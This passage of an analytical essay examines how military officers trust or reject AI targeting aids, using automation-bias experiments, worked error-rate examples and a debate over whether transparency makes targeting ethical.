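Others regard human control as a condition of legitimate use, whether or not it reassures anyone. Lushenko quotes the British Ministry of Defence, which insisted in 2024 that forces must always consider meaningful human control throughout a system's life. According to the ICRC, the law also requires a person to judge whether a target is lawful, and a commander cannot hand over that duty by trusting the software. On this view, if software filters the evidence so heavily that her approval is a formality, the force should restore her control. Lushenko also quotes Elke Schwarz, a scholar at Queen Mary University of London, who says control requires a predictable,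 well-tested system and a user who has training, time to intervene, and enough information about the target, the system and the context.

These positions are closer than they look. Balis and O'Neill set legal and ethical questions aside and accept that human oversight may sometimes be the only protection against a biased or inscrutable system. The education they propose would also help a commander meet Schwarz's conditions. The main conflict is over systems that act faster than a person can judge. When a missile is about to hit a ship, there is a good case for letting software respond within limits that people set beforehand. That case is much weaker for a list of targets, because a headquarters that has only 72 seconds for each can choose to examine fewer.

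An article in War on the Rocks argues that if lawyers and compliance officers define trust, the Pentagon will invest in explanations and human approval, which help more with assigning blame after a failure than with winning wars. Blame is useful in that it gives an officer who must answer for a strike a reason to check the target, but if she lacks the time and information to check it, she will be blamed for errors she could not have caught.

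### The Air Force's effort to make leaders comfortable with agents

The US Air Force is preparing its people to work with AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as giving advice. In *Will airmen trust AI?*, Tucker (2026) reported in September that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions.

Existing doctrine gives operators little help when an agent surprises them. In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot of uncrewed combat aircraft says aircrews traditionally treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, although an agent's unexpected action may be right. The pilot proposes an "agent manual" that would give the risk of each task as a probability, based on how hard the task is for the agent, and account for how much attention the operator can spare. Without such guidance, the pilot argues, operators will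 have no reason to trust agents. Air Force headquarters is already changing its flying publications. But an operator who has learned to expect surprises may mistake an error for a good decision, so the manual's probabilities would have to come from tests.

Much of the training is still general. Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an Air Force team of about 100 people was preparing a course to give everyone basic AI literacy. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* describes a four-phase plan, dated 1 September, from Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and supplies the service's equipment. The command must catalogue its data and AI uses, organise oversight and train staff before it starts promoting approved AI platforms. Training staff first is sensible, but a literacy course can teach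 an officer only that models sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence. She also needs to know how often her own aid is wrong in conditions such as dust.

Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, commander of the US Army's cyber command, said that his staff decide which tasks AI agents may perform alone and give them more autonomy as they demonstrate their capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). For now, a person remains involved in all the agents' work. It is right to tie permission to performance, but this approach would be more rigorous with an error limit for each task. Without one, an agent may appear reliable only because nobody noticed its failures.

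### Whether more trust is the right goal

Efforts to make officers comfortable with AI assume that they trust it too little, and an institution that wants adoption may raise trust without making an aid more reliable. In Lushenko's survey, international regulation raised trust by 0.09, almost as much as moving to maximum precision, which raised it by 0.11. Regulation might lead to better testing, but announcing it would not stop an aid from mistaking farm trucks for launchers.

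The Pentagon has strong incentives to encourage use, since its January strategy measures how fast and how widely the department adopts AI. *Trust Cannot Be Coded* (Smith, 2026), an article from an Air Force base, opens with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's promise to win by becoming an "AI-first" force. Companies benefit from trust too. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports a call to build trust, made at an Air Force conference that September by Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, which makes anti-drone weapons. Hiatt reasonably argued that an operator with seconds to stop a drone attack needs to trust the system, but that need is not evidence that the system works.

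Suppose an aid raises 100 launcher alerts, of which 70 are right, and officers act on 60% of the alerts without being able to tell which are right. They strike 42 launchers and 18 harmless vehicles. If a campaign to build trust persuades them to act on 90%, they strike 63 launchers and 27 harmless vehicles, an increase of 21 launchers and nine false strikes. If a false strike is nine times as bad as a miss, the harm from the extra false strikes is almost four times the benefit of hitting the extra launchers.

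Too little trust also does harm. Balis and O'Neill describe how NASA, fearing a failure, had large teams of engineers micromanage its early Mars rovers instead of making full use of their autonomy. An army that ignores a good aid will miss launchers it could have found. Raising trust is therefore right when officers expect less of an aid than tests show it can do.

A force can check whether officers' trust matches an aid's accuracy by asking how many of 100 labels they expect to be right in each condition, then comparing their answers with test results. Suppose they answer 70 for both clear air and dust, while tests give 90 in clear air and 40 in dust. These officers should trust the aid more in clear air and less in dust. A general campaign to make them comfortable with AI would make them overestimate its accuracy in dust even more.

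## How often users follow wrong advice and reject right advice

To learn how people use an aid's advice, researchers record whether each piece of advice was right and whether the person followed it. Asking officers how many labels they expect to be right shows only what they believe about the aid. The table uses invented figures to show how one officer responded to 100 launcher alerts.

| | She follows the alert | She rejects the alert | Total |
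|---|---|---|---|
| Alert is right | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Alert is wrong | 6 | 24 | 30 |

She followed 6 of the 30 wrong alerts, or 20%, and rejected 7 of the 70 right ones, or 10%. Each count should be divided by the number of alerts of that kind, not by all 100. Dividing the 6 errors by 100 gives a lower rate, 6%, only because most of the alerts were right.

Her overall agreement with the aid is 69%, but this figure is a poor measure of her judgement. A second officer could also follow 69 of the 100 alerts, 48 of them right and 21 wrong. He would then have followed 70% of the wrong advice and rejected 31% of the right advice. A headquarters that logged only how often its officers accepted alerts could not distinguish between the two officers.

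Henrique and Santos (2025) say in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* that there is no standard way to combine the two rates into one measure of calibrated trust. They propose measuring how much a team lost compared with the best decisions it could have made. If a false strike is nine times as bad as a miss, the first officer, with 6 false strikes and 7 misses, lost 6 × 9 + 7 = 61, and the second, with 21 false strikes and 22 misses, lost 21 × 9 + 22 = 211.

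Rejecting right advice can be as deadly as following wrong advice. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

A person can also agree with advice without being influenced by it. If there are only two possible answers, someone who ignores the aid and is right 80% of the time will still agree with 20% of its wrong advice. Researchers therefore often ask for an answer before showing the advice, then count how often people change their answers.

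### The West Point experiment

The most direct public evidence from military personnel comes from the experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?*, which asked participants to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To resemble the cadets, the members of the public were all aged 25 or under and had attended university.

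In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The source was described as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still undergoing it. A computer randomly chose the source, its description and whether the advice was right.

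| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched after AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Switched after human advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Switched after advice described as well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched after advice described as still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
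| Did not follow right AI advice, as a share of the trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did. The absolute switching rates are less certain, because the paper lists them as 14% for cadets and 23% for the public in its summary statistics and doesn't explain why these differ from the other reported figures. In both sets of figures, cadets switched slightly more than half as often as the public.

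Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the advice was described as coming from a well-tested source, while the description made almost no difference to the public. The cadets' response is encouraging, because officers should give more weight to an aid that has passed thorough tests. But it could not help them here, because the advice was wrong about half the time however its source was described.

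The researchers conclude that cadets' trust in AI is better calibrated than the public's. The cadets may instead have been more confident in their own answers, since they were almost as reluctant to switch after advice from a human as after advice from AI. They had good reason to be confident, because they got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing.

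The gap between the groups remains when the rates are adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in AI, age and sex. However, five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment probably accounted for only part of the difference in skill.

The dates are also a problem, because the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The researchers reply that recognising aircraft does not require knowledge of technology, and that most people still know little about AI. The first point is convincing, but confirming the second would require another survey of the public.

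Cadets were not assigned to West Point at random, so the experiment cannot show that training caused the difference. People who choose a military academy and are admitted may already differ from their peers. The evidence therefore does not fully support the headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). In the article, Horowitz was more cautious. He said that the results suggest training could work and that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military.

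The experiment also could not measure how often people overlook something because the aid did not flag it, since participants could change their answer only after receiving advice.

### What the 44% figure counts

The paper describes the 44.4% as the cadets' rate of algorithm aversion, but given the number of trials, it probably measures something else. An aversion rate of 44.4% would mean that the cadets rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice.

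The researchers write that they counted only easier rounds in which AI advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the 516 rounds they report seem to include some in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of rounds, so we would expect about 519 easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44). Advice that was right or wrong at random should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of these. The paper's appendix does not clarify which rounds were counted.

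If this reading is correct, the 3.9% is a share of all trials, including those with right advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 20 of the 516 trials, but only about 258 of those trials would have contained wrong advice, which makes the rate 7.8%. The same calculation for the public gives 143 of 796, or 18.0%. Both are close to the adjusted rates of 8.3% and 18.2%, which the researchers calculated from wrong advice alone, so the adjusted rates are better to quote.

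The 44.4% figure is harder to correct. It represents 229 trials in which the AI was right and the cadet did not switch, and in many of these the cadet had probably already given the right answer. If cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice, then about 199 of the 258 trials with right advice needed no correction. Cadets would have kept a wrong answer in about 30 of the other 59, or 51%. If time pressure meant their first answers were right only 60% of the time, the rate would be about 72%.

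The true rate of rejecting right advice could therefore be higher than 44%, but these estimates are too rough to use. For the same reason, the similar figures for cadets and the public do not show that both groups are equally averse to AI. The researchers could resolve this by publishing how often right advice contradicted a wrong first answer, and how often people then kept their wrong answer.

### Whether knowing about AI helps

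The public sample came from a larger survey. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same task to 9,000 adults in the nine countries and measured their background in AI, a combination of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with somewhat more background, then fell to 16% for those with the most.

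Horowitz and Kahn interpret this curve as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. On their account, complete beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge rely on it about as much as they should.

The curve alone cannot establish this, because it counts switches to right and wrong advice together. The people with the most background in AI switched least, so by that measure they were more averse to AI than the beginners. The share of switches that corrected a mistake is better evidence. Among people who had done poorly in practice, that share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

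The evidence that a little knowledge goes with more switching is stronger than the evidence about experts, because the sample included few experts. Only 25 of about 9,000 respondents answered both knowledge questions fully correctly, and three quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1.

The average respondent got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is that poor at the task has good reason to accept advice from a source that has undergone "extensive testing". Some of what the survey measures as automation bias may therefore be a reasonable response to being bad at identifying aircraft.

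### An experiment in which labels made no detectable difference

An Australian experiment found that advice had no clear influence in either direction. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 cadets and trainee officers to act as the gunner of a remote weapon protecting colleagues. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, carrying either a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera or phone. They could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

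Some clips had no labels, and others had correct or incorrect labels that imitated the output of object-recognition software. Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to how often participants made the right decision.

A result like this can mean that the labels had no effect, or that the experiment was too small to detect one. The 81 participants made 972 decisions, which the researchers divided among four analyses. They do not report the smallest effect the experiment could have detected, but their margins of error give a rough idea. In the most precise analysis, a right label could have raised the share of correct decisions from 50% to 60%, or lowered it to 40%, without producing a significant result. An aid that changed one in ten decisions to shoot would matter a great deal.

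Still, correct labels could have improved decisions considerably in some clips. The researchers' model implies that, in the sharper version of one scene, participants decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but shot him about 71% of the time when he carried a camera. If labels had reliably corrected this mistake, the results would probably have shown it. They might not have shown a small benefit, because the analysis averaged the effect of labels over the rifle and camera clips. In the other scene, participants decided correctly about 95% of the time, so correct labels could hardly have improved their decisions.

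Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants trusted their own eyes more than the labels, partly because the instructions warned that labels could be wrong. They caution that labels may matter more in complex or stressful situations.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found, by contrast, that people in simulations reversed their identifications of enemies and civilians when a robot disagreed with them at random. They had to judge uncertain images, whereas the Australian cadets could watch the stranger for up to 20 seconds. People may defer to a machine more when they cannot easily check its advice, although the two experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure.

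### What makes each error more likely

Research outside the armed forces supports the idea that checking advice matters. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) summarises earlier reviews which found that time pressure, heavy workloads and advice that is hard to verify increase automation bias. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people prescribing medicines checked less when software helped them. When the software was wrong, those who checked less made more mistakes.

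A busier task does not always have this effect. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks changed how often people made such errors. Workload may matter mainly when it prevents people from checking the advice. An officer with 72 seconds per target could verify a label if the video were already on her screen, but not if she had to request it from another headquarters.

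In the survey by Horowitz and Kahn, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds could combine less time with more hidden features, and they always came last, so the survey cannot show how much of the increase came from time pressure.

A review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People who rarely see an aid fail have little reason to look for its mistakes.

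A more accurate aid can lead to fewer errors even if officers follow a larger share of its wrong advice. Suppose one aid is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases and officers follow 20% of its wrong advice, which leads to 40 errors. If a better aid is wrong in 20 cases and officers follow 90% of its wrong advice, they will make 18 errors. But if the enemy adopts a new disguise and the better aid starts to fail in 300 cases, officers who have stopped checking its advice will make 270 errors at the same 90% rate.

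People can start to trust an aid after very few successes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated breast scans with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
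|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. Ten right answers in a row are weak evidence that an aid is reliable. *Check the box!* cites research finding that people who encounter errors during their first training session check more afterwards.

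The radiologists' much higher error rate is not directly comparable with the cadets' 8.3%, because it includes mistakes the radiologists would have made without any suggestion. The cadets' figure counts only changes to an answer they had already given. Committing to an answer first may also have made the cadets more likely to keep it.

Self-confidence makes people less likely to accept advice of either kind. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, respondents who got every practice round wrong switched their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. Resisting advice is reasonable when confidence reflects skill, but an overconfident officer will reject corrections she needs.

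People also judge an aid by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin, cited by Henrique and Santos, found that agreement strongly influenced reliance when people had little information about an AI system's accuracy. This can mislead an officer who makes the same errors as the aid. If both mistake a farm truck for a launcher, their agreement will increase her trust in the aid when it should fall.

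High stakes can make people less or more willing to rely on a decision aid. Participants in Shereshevsky's experiment were less willing to approve strikes based on an aid's information when many civilians could die. Dobos and colleagues describe the opposite risk, "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine because it lets them share the blame for a terrible outcome.

Whether the advice favors action or inaction may also matter. People tend to blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. An officer who fears blame may therefore reject a correct alert that would lead to a strike, but readily accept a label that wrongly identifies a launcher as harmless.

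### Whether people and AI do better together

Experiments across many fields suggest that people with AI usually do better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two does better alone. Armed forces often assume instead that an officer with an aid will outperform both. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by convention. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations.

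The exact figures may contain errors, because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied widely between experiments. But the same researchers found a similar pattern in a conventional review in 2024, which covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. There, humans and AI working together fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.23.

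The 2024 review also found that the outcome depended on who was better at the task. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people and AI together beat people alone by 0.46 when people were more accurate, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses were in decision tasks, while working together improved results in content creation. It also reports that the review found no overall effect in studies from 2022 and 2023. The newer figure of −0.35 suggests that the problem persists.

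The two rates at the start of this section explain how a person can make a good aid worse. Suppose there are two possible answers and the aid is right with probability *a*. If the person rejects a share *r* of its right advice and corrects a share *c* of its wrong advice, their combined accuracy is

*a* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*

The person improves on the aid only if (1 − *a*) × *c* is greater than *a* × *r*, where *a* is the share of the aid's advice that is right, *c* is the share of its errors that the person catches, and *r* is the share of its right advice that the person rejects. If the aid is right 90% of the time, someone who catches half of its errors must reject less than about 5.6% of its right advice to improve on it. If the aid is right 98% of the time, the limit falls to about 1%.

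*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone is 73% accurate, people alone are 55% accurate and the two together are 69% accurate. People would produce that combined result, four percentage points below the AI alone, if they corrected 40% of the AI's errors but rejected 20% of its right answers.

In targeting, an officer's check can lower accuracy and still reduce harm. Suppose 90 of an aid's 100 alerts are right, and the officer rejects five of the ten wrong alerts but also nine of the right ones. Accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. But if a false strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, expected harm falls from 10 × 9 = 90 to 5 × 9 + 9 = 54. A force should therefore decide whether to keep the check by measuring how many errors of each kind the officer adds and removes, not by accuracy alone.

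People may be able to cope when conditions differ from those in the aid's training data, which is a common argument for keeping a person involved, but they may not recognise such cases or know when to overrule the aid. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which people working with AI did not outperform the AI alone on unfamiliar examples in three difficult tasks. The AI systems in that study are now old, and the participants were not officers judging familiar terrain, so forces would need to repeat the test with their own aids and staff.

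Dividing the work may help more than having a person review every answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but they stress that this is an association and may reflect other features of the experiments. A headquarters could test the idea by having the aid search hours of drone video and analysts judge only the vehicles it flags. It would then compare the misses and false alarms under this arrangement with those of analysts alone, the aid alone, and analysts who review all the video with the aid's labels shown.

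## What to show the commander, and whether transparency makes the aid ethical

An officer can correct a decision aid's mistakes only if she has something to check its advice against, such as the drone video it labelled. CSET's *Trusted Partners* observes that defence research has paid less attention to trust itself than to features meant to build trust into the system, such as transparency, explainability and auditability. CSET considers them necessary but not sufficient for calibrated trust.

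"Transparency" can mean showing the source data behind an output or the software's confidence in it, explaining the software's reasoning, or keeping records that let others investigate. The table shows roughly how each would work for a launcher label.

| What the aid provides | Decision it helps | Cost in time | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data, with dates | Whether the evidence supports the label and is still current | Perhaps 30 seconds or more per target | It may leave out evidence that points the other way |
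| Confidence score | Whether to act, wait or use another sensor | A glance | It may be far too high in conditions that testers did not cover |
| Explanation of the reasoning | Whether the software responded to something relevant | A few seconds for a highlighted image, longer for text | It may be convincing but wrong about how the software reached its output |
| Records | Whether to keep using the aid, and who is responsible for an error | Almost none during the attack if logging is automatic, but days for investigators | A logged approval may look like a careful check |

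### Source data and its age

When an aid identifies an object, the source data is usually the most useful thing to show the commander, because she can judge it herself. If the aid labels a truck a "launcher" but the video shows it carrying hay, she can reject the label without knowing how the software works.

She also needs to know how old the data is. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) interprets a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, as an example of what happens when outdated or incomplete intelligence is fed into systems designed to turn it into decisions faster. An explanation of a model's reasoning would not expose this kind of error, because a model can reason correctly from an old record. A date beside each source is quick to read and could prompt an officer to ask for a new image of a building last photographed years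 ago.

An officer who spends 72 seconds on each target can handle 50 an hour, but only about 35 if examining the sources adds 30 seconds to each. A headquarters in a hurry may therefore put the sources behind a button, where nobody opens them. A reasonable compromise is to display the newest image and any source that conflicts with the label, and to make the rest available with one click.

Information about sources can also be lost before it reaches the commander. According to the NZ Herald, intelligence reports for Israel's senior leaders did not indicate how the army had obtained the intelligence, including whether it came from human analysts. A leader reading one would not know which questions to ask about it.

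A commander who can check the source of everything on the screen still cannot tell what the software removed. An article in War on the Rocks calls this filtering "decision space construction" and distinguishes it from automation bias, because the commander never sees the better option.

In the earlier example, an aid reduces 1,000 vehicles to 68 alerts and misses one launcher. Commanders cannot discover the miss from the video behind the alerts, because the launcher is among the 932 vehicles the aid rejected. Analysts could check a random 50 of the rejected vehicles each day, but they would find that launcher only about one time in 20, so they would need many days of samples to estimate how often the aid misses launchers. Software that proposes plans could list the options it discarded and the constraint that ruled out each one.

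### The *Black Box Warfare* experiments

*Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026) is the most relevant research on what to show military personnel. Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross built a close replica of a decision aid used in real targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found that participants were more willing to approve strikes on a human's advice than on an aid's, unless they received more detail.

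It is unclear how large these effects were, because neither the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support* on his security blog, nor Shereshevsky's own account gives effect sizes. The two also differ slightly. According to the abstract, explanatory features reduced the aversion to AI, while Shereshevsky says that more detail eliminated the gap.

Both descriptions could fit the same result. If each experiment had about 1,000 participants, split evenly between the two sources of advice, and each person judged one strike, the margin of error on the difference would be about six percentage points. A real difference of five points could then easily go undetected.

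The abstract calls the added features "explainable AI", but they may have been closer to source data. Citing pages of the paper, a reader's comment under Schneier's post describes them as three points of source data per scenario. The comment also indicates that only the second experiment included them. If so, the evidence that detail closed the gap comes from comparing two experiments, which may have differed in participants or timing. Randomly assigning the detail within one experiment would give stronger evidence.

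More basically, it is unclear whether the participants made better decisions. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants assess intelligence from AI or human analysts to see which they defer to more. Neither the description nor the abstract mentions scoring decisions as right or wrong. The reported results concern approvals, and more approvals are an improvement only if the extra strikes are on the right targets.

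The table illustrates the difference with invented results for 100 recommended strikes, 60 on right targets and 40 on wrong ones. As before, a false strike counts nine times as heavily as a miss.

| | Right targets approved | Wrong targets approved | All approvals | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No source data | 35 | 15 | 50 | 160 |
| Source data helps officers spot errors | 52 | 8 | 60 | 80 |
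| Source data only reassures officers | 42 | 18 | 60 | 180 |

An experiment that counted only approvals would show the same increase in the last two rows, although harm halves in one and rises in the other. According to the abstract, the added features promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the aid's recommendations, which is mildly encouraging, but an officer can think carefully and still be wrong. According to the reader's comment, men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. None of these traits makes a target more likely to be the right one, so the approval rate is a poor measure of judgement.

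Serhan (2024), in *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza*, reported for TIME that Israeli officers said they sometimes deferred to programs that suggest bombing targets. This report and the finding of aversion could both be true, because the experiments compared advice from software with advice from people. If officers approved 90% of the aid's recommendations and 95% of the analysts', researchers would report an aversion to algorithms even though the officers approved almost everything.

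The replica would be good for settling this. Researchers could load it with past cases in which investigators later established who or what the target was, randomly vary the detail shown, and give some participants only the 20 seconds that officers in Gaza reportedly spent on each target. They could then report how often each display led people to approve wrong targets and reject right ones.

### Confidence scores that replace judgement

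A confidence score is quick to read, so a hurried officer may read nothing else. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) quotes a former British army officer with Israeli military connections who claims that Israeli target officers will accept a probability of about 80%. He says the figure might be 95% for a low-value target and as low as 60% for a high-value one. This is one man's account rather than an official rule.

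A sliding scale makes some sense, but a 60% threshold implies that a false strike is only one and a half times as bad as a missed target, even before counting harm to anyone nearby.

The same man gives 83.5% as an example of a score an officer might approve. Testers would need to check about 21,000 cases to establish such a figure to within half a percentage point. Displaying "right in 40 of 50 similar cases" would be more honest, and would also show the officer how little evidence supports the number.

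Confidence scores are most dangerous when conditions change, as they did for the Air Force program that reported high confidence in wrong answers about missiles seen from overhead. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that operators cannot be relied on to spot such failures in time.

One possible remedy is a second score for how closely the input resembles the model's training data. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), used one with software that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer. Their "reliability score" compares how the model processes a new image with how it processed similar training images. A low score means that the new image differs from what the model was trained on.

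In one of their examples, the software gave a melanoma score of 98 out of 100, and a map of the areas that most influenced the model overlapped by 90% with experts' outline of the lesion. But the reliability score was only 11. A user who saw just the melanoma score and the map would have had no warning. A similar reliability score might have flagged the overhead images on which the Air Force program failed, but testers would have to check that the score drops when accuracy does.

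### Whether explanations and warnings improve reliance

Ventura and colleagues also tested what users should learn about an aid before they start. In October 2025 they recruited a representative British sample of 418 people and randomly gave each person one of five briefings. One briefing had no examples. The others showed confident predictions, unconfident predictions, one of each, or one of each plus a warning. The warning showed that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the output even though the lesion was the same.

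Each participant then judged 15 cases, with a bonus for accurately estimating the quality of the predictions. The researchers compared these judgements with the software's actual performance. They had expected the warning to produce the best-calibrated trust. It was the only briefing that reliably affected calibration, and it did so only in judgements of individual cases. Participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. The particular cases they saw explained much more of the variation in their answers than the briefing did.

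The participants were members of the public rating software, not officers deciding whether to strike. The study is therefore a reason to test similar warnings with officers, for instance by showing them the same truck with and without dust so they can see the label change. It is also a reason not to expect much from a short briefing alone.

Ventura and colleagues review earlier research which found that explanations can make software seem more transparent and raise trust without reliably improving decisions. Explanations can also create misplaced confidence when people treat them as arguments for the answer rather than as evidence to examine.

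Suppose, for example, that the aid highlights a long shape on the back of the truck under the trees. If the shape is a launch tube, the highlight directs the officer to the right evidence, but if it is an irrigation pipe, the highlight gives her a reason to believe the mistake and may distract her from the sacks of fertiliser beside it. Testers should therefore measure separately how an explanation changes the acceptance of right labels and of wrong ones.

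The order in which the screen shows information also matters. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which people had to commit to their own answer before they saw the AI's. This reduced over-reliance and could improve the joint result, even when the AI also gave explanations. A targeting screen could do the same by showing the video first and adding the AI's label after the officer has recorded a view. That would add a few seconds per target, and the officer would need enough skill for her first answer to be useful.

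Users often give more weight to what they have seen an aid do than to its stated accuracy, according to the same review. An officer who has watched six correct labels in a row may pay little attention to a warning that the aid is "40% accurate in dust". She is more likely to heed it if it appears next to the label when there is dust, rather than on a page she read a month earlier.

### Records for investigators

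Detailed records help investigators find out why a strike went wrong, but they do little for the officer who has to decide at the time. A useful record would include the software version, the images and reports the software used, the label and score it gave, what the officer's screen displayed, who approved the strike and how long they took. Without the version, investigators may be unable to reproduce the output after an update.

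If a strike hit a farm truck, a log that contained only "launcher, approved" would not show why. If the video was clear but the officer had it open for only four seconds, the headquarters probably needs to reduce her workload or change her instructions. If dust obscured the truck and the aid still displayed a score of 80%, the developer needs to fix the score. If the label was right but the launcher then drove away and a farm truck parked in its place, both the officer and the aid may have done well with old information.

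Records also have to reach someone who can use them. Deeks points out in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that national security decisions are among the most consequential a government makes and usually the least transparent to the public. AI adds a second layer of opacity. A force that keeps excellent but secret logs can learn from its mistakes, but the public still has to take its word for what happened. Inspectors or members of parliament with security clearance could examine the logs without publishing them, but this would help only if the government let them choose the cases.

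### Whether transparency makes an aid ethical

Some writers treat transparency as a condition of ethical use. Carroll, in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, asks whether commanders can remain accountable when they cannot see the logic guiding their decisions. Responsible Statecraft argues that with algorithmic targeting, the commanders who authorise a strike, the lawyers who assess it and the courts that might judge it cannot know the basis for the strike. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) calls on states to give explainability higher priority.

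The case for this view is strong because an officer who must answer for a strike has to be able to say why she thought the target was lawful. Transparency can also expose errors in time to prevent harm. Software might mark a man as a militant mainly because he shares a chat group with a suspect. If the screen shows that reason, an analyst who knows that the group is for neighbours buying water can object. She would have no basis for objecting if she saw only a score of 85. After a strike, a survivor or a relative needs the same information to contest the official account. The unreleased review of the 2019 raid in Syria might have given that information to the man who lost an arm.

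However, Responsible Statecraft goes too far in calling the basis of any such strike unknowable. If an officer sees launch tubes in the video, she can tell a court what she saw, even if she can't describe any of the model's calculations. Opacity also doesn't remove the legal responsibility that the ICRC describes. It is a serious problem when the model's output is the only basis for the strike.

The main counterargument is that someone can use a perfectly transparent aid for a cruel purpose. Suppose an aid tracks a junior fighter to his home. It displays the phone records, gives a well-calibrated 97% probability that he is there, and correctly estimates that eight relatives are with him. The officer understands everything on the screen. If she approves the strike, the relatives still die, and the clear display has made the strike easier to carry out.

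In such a case, the policy itself is wrong. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* attributes civilian harm to an army's methods as well as its weapons, and counts the threshold for acceptable collateral damage among those methods. Displaying that threshold on a screen does not lower it. Transparency also does not settle how many lawful targets a force should attack, the concern behind Shereshevsky and Shany's argument for restraint.

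Talk of transparency may make a harmful policy look respectable. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) argues that terms such as "surgical strikes" and "precision targeting" shape how people understand, justify and normalise violence. "Explainable AI" could do the same if officials say that every strike had a documented reason without discussing whether the reasons were good.

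Supporters of transparency can reply that it makes a cruel policy easier to prove. If the log shows that an officer saw "eight relatives present" and approved the strike, a prosecutor has evidence that she knew they were there. This is a good reply, but it depends on a prosecutor who can obtain the log and is willing to act on it, and even then the prosecution comes too late to protect the family.

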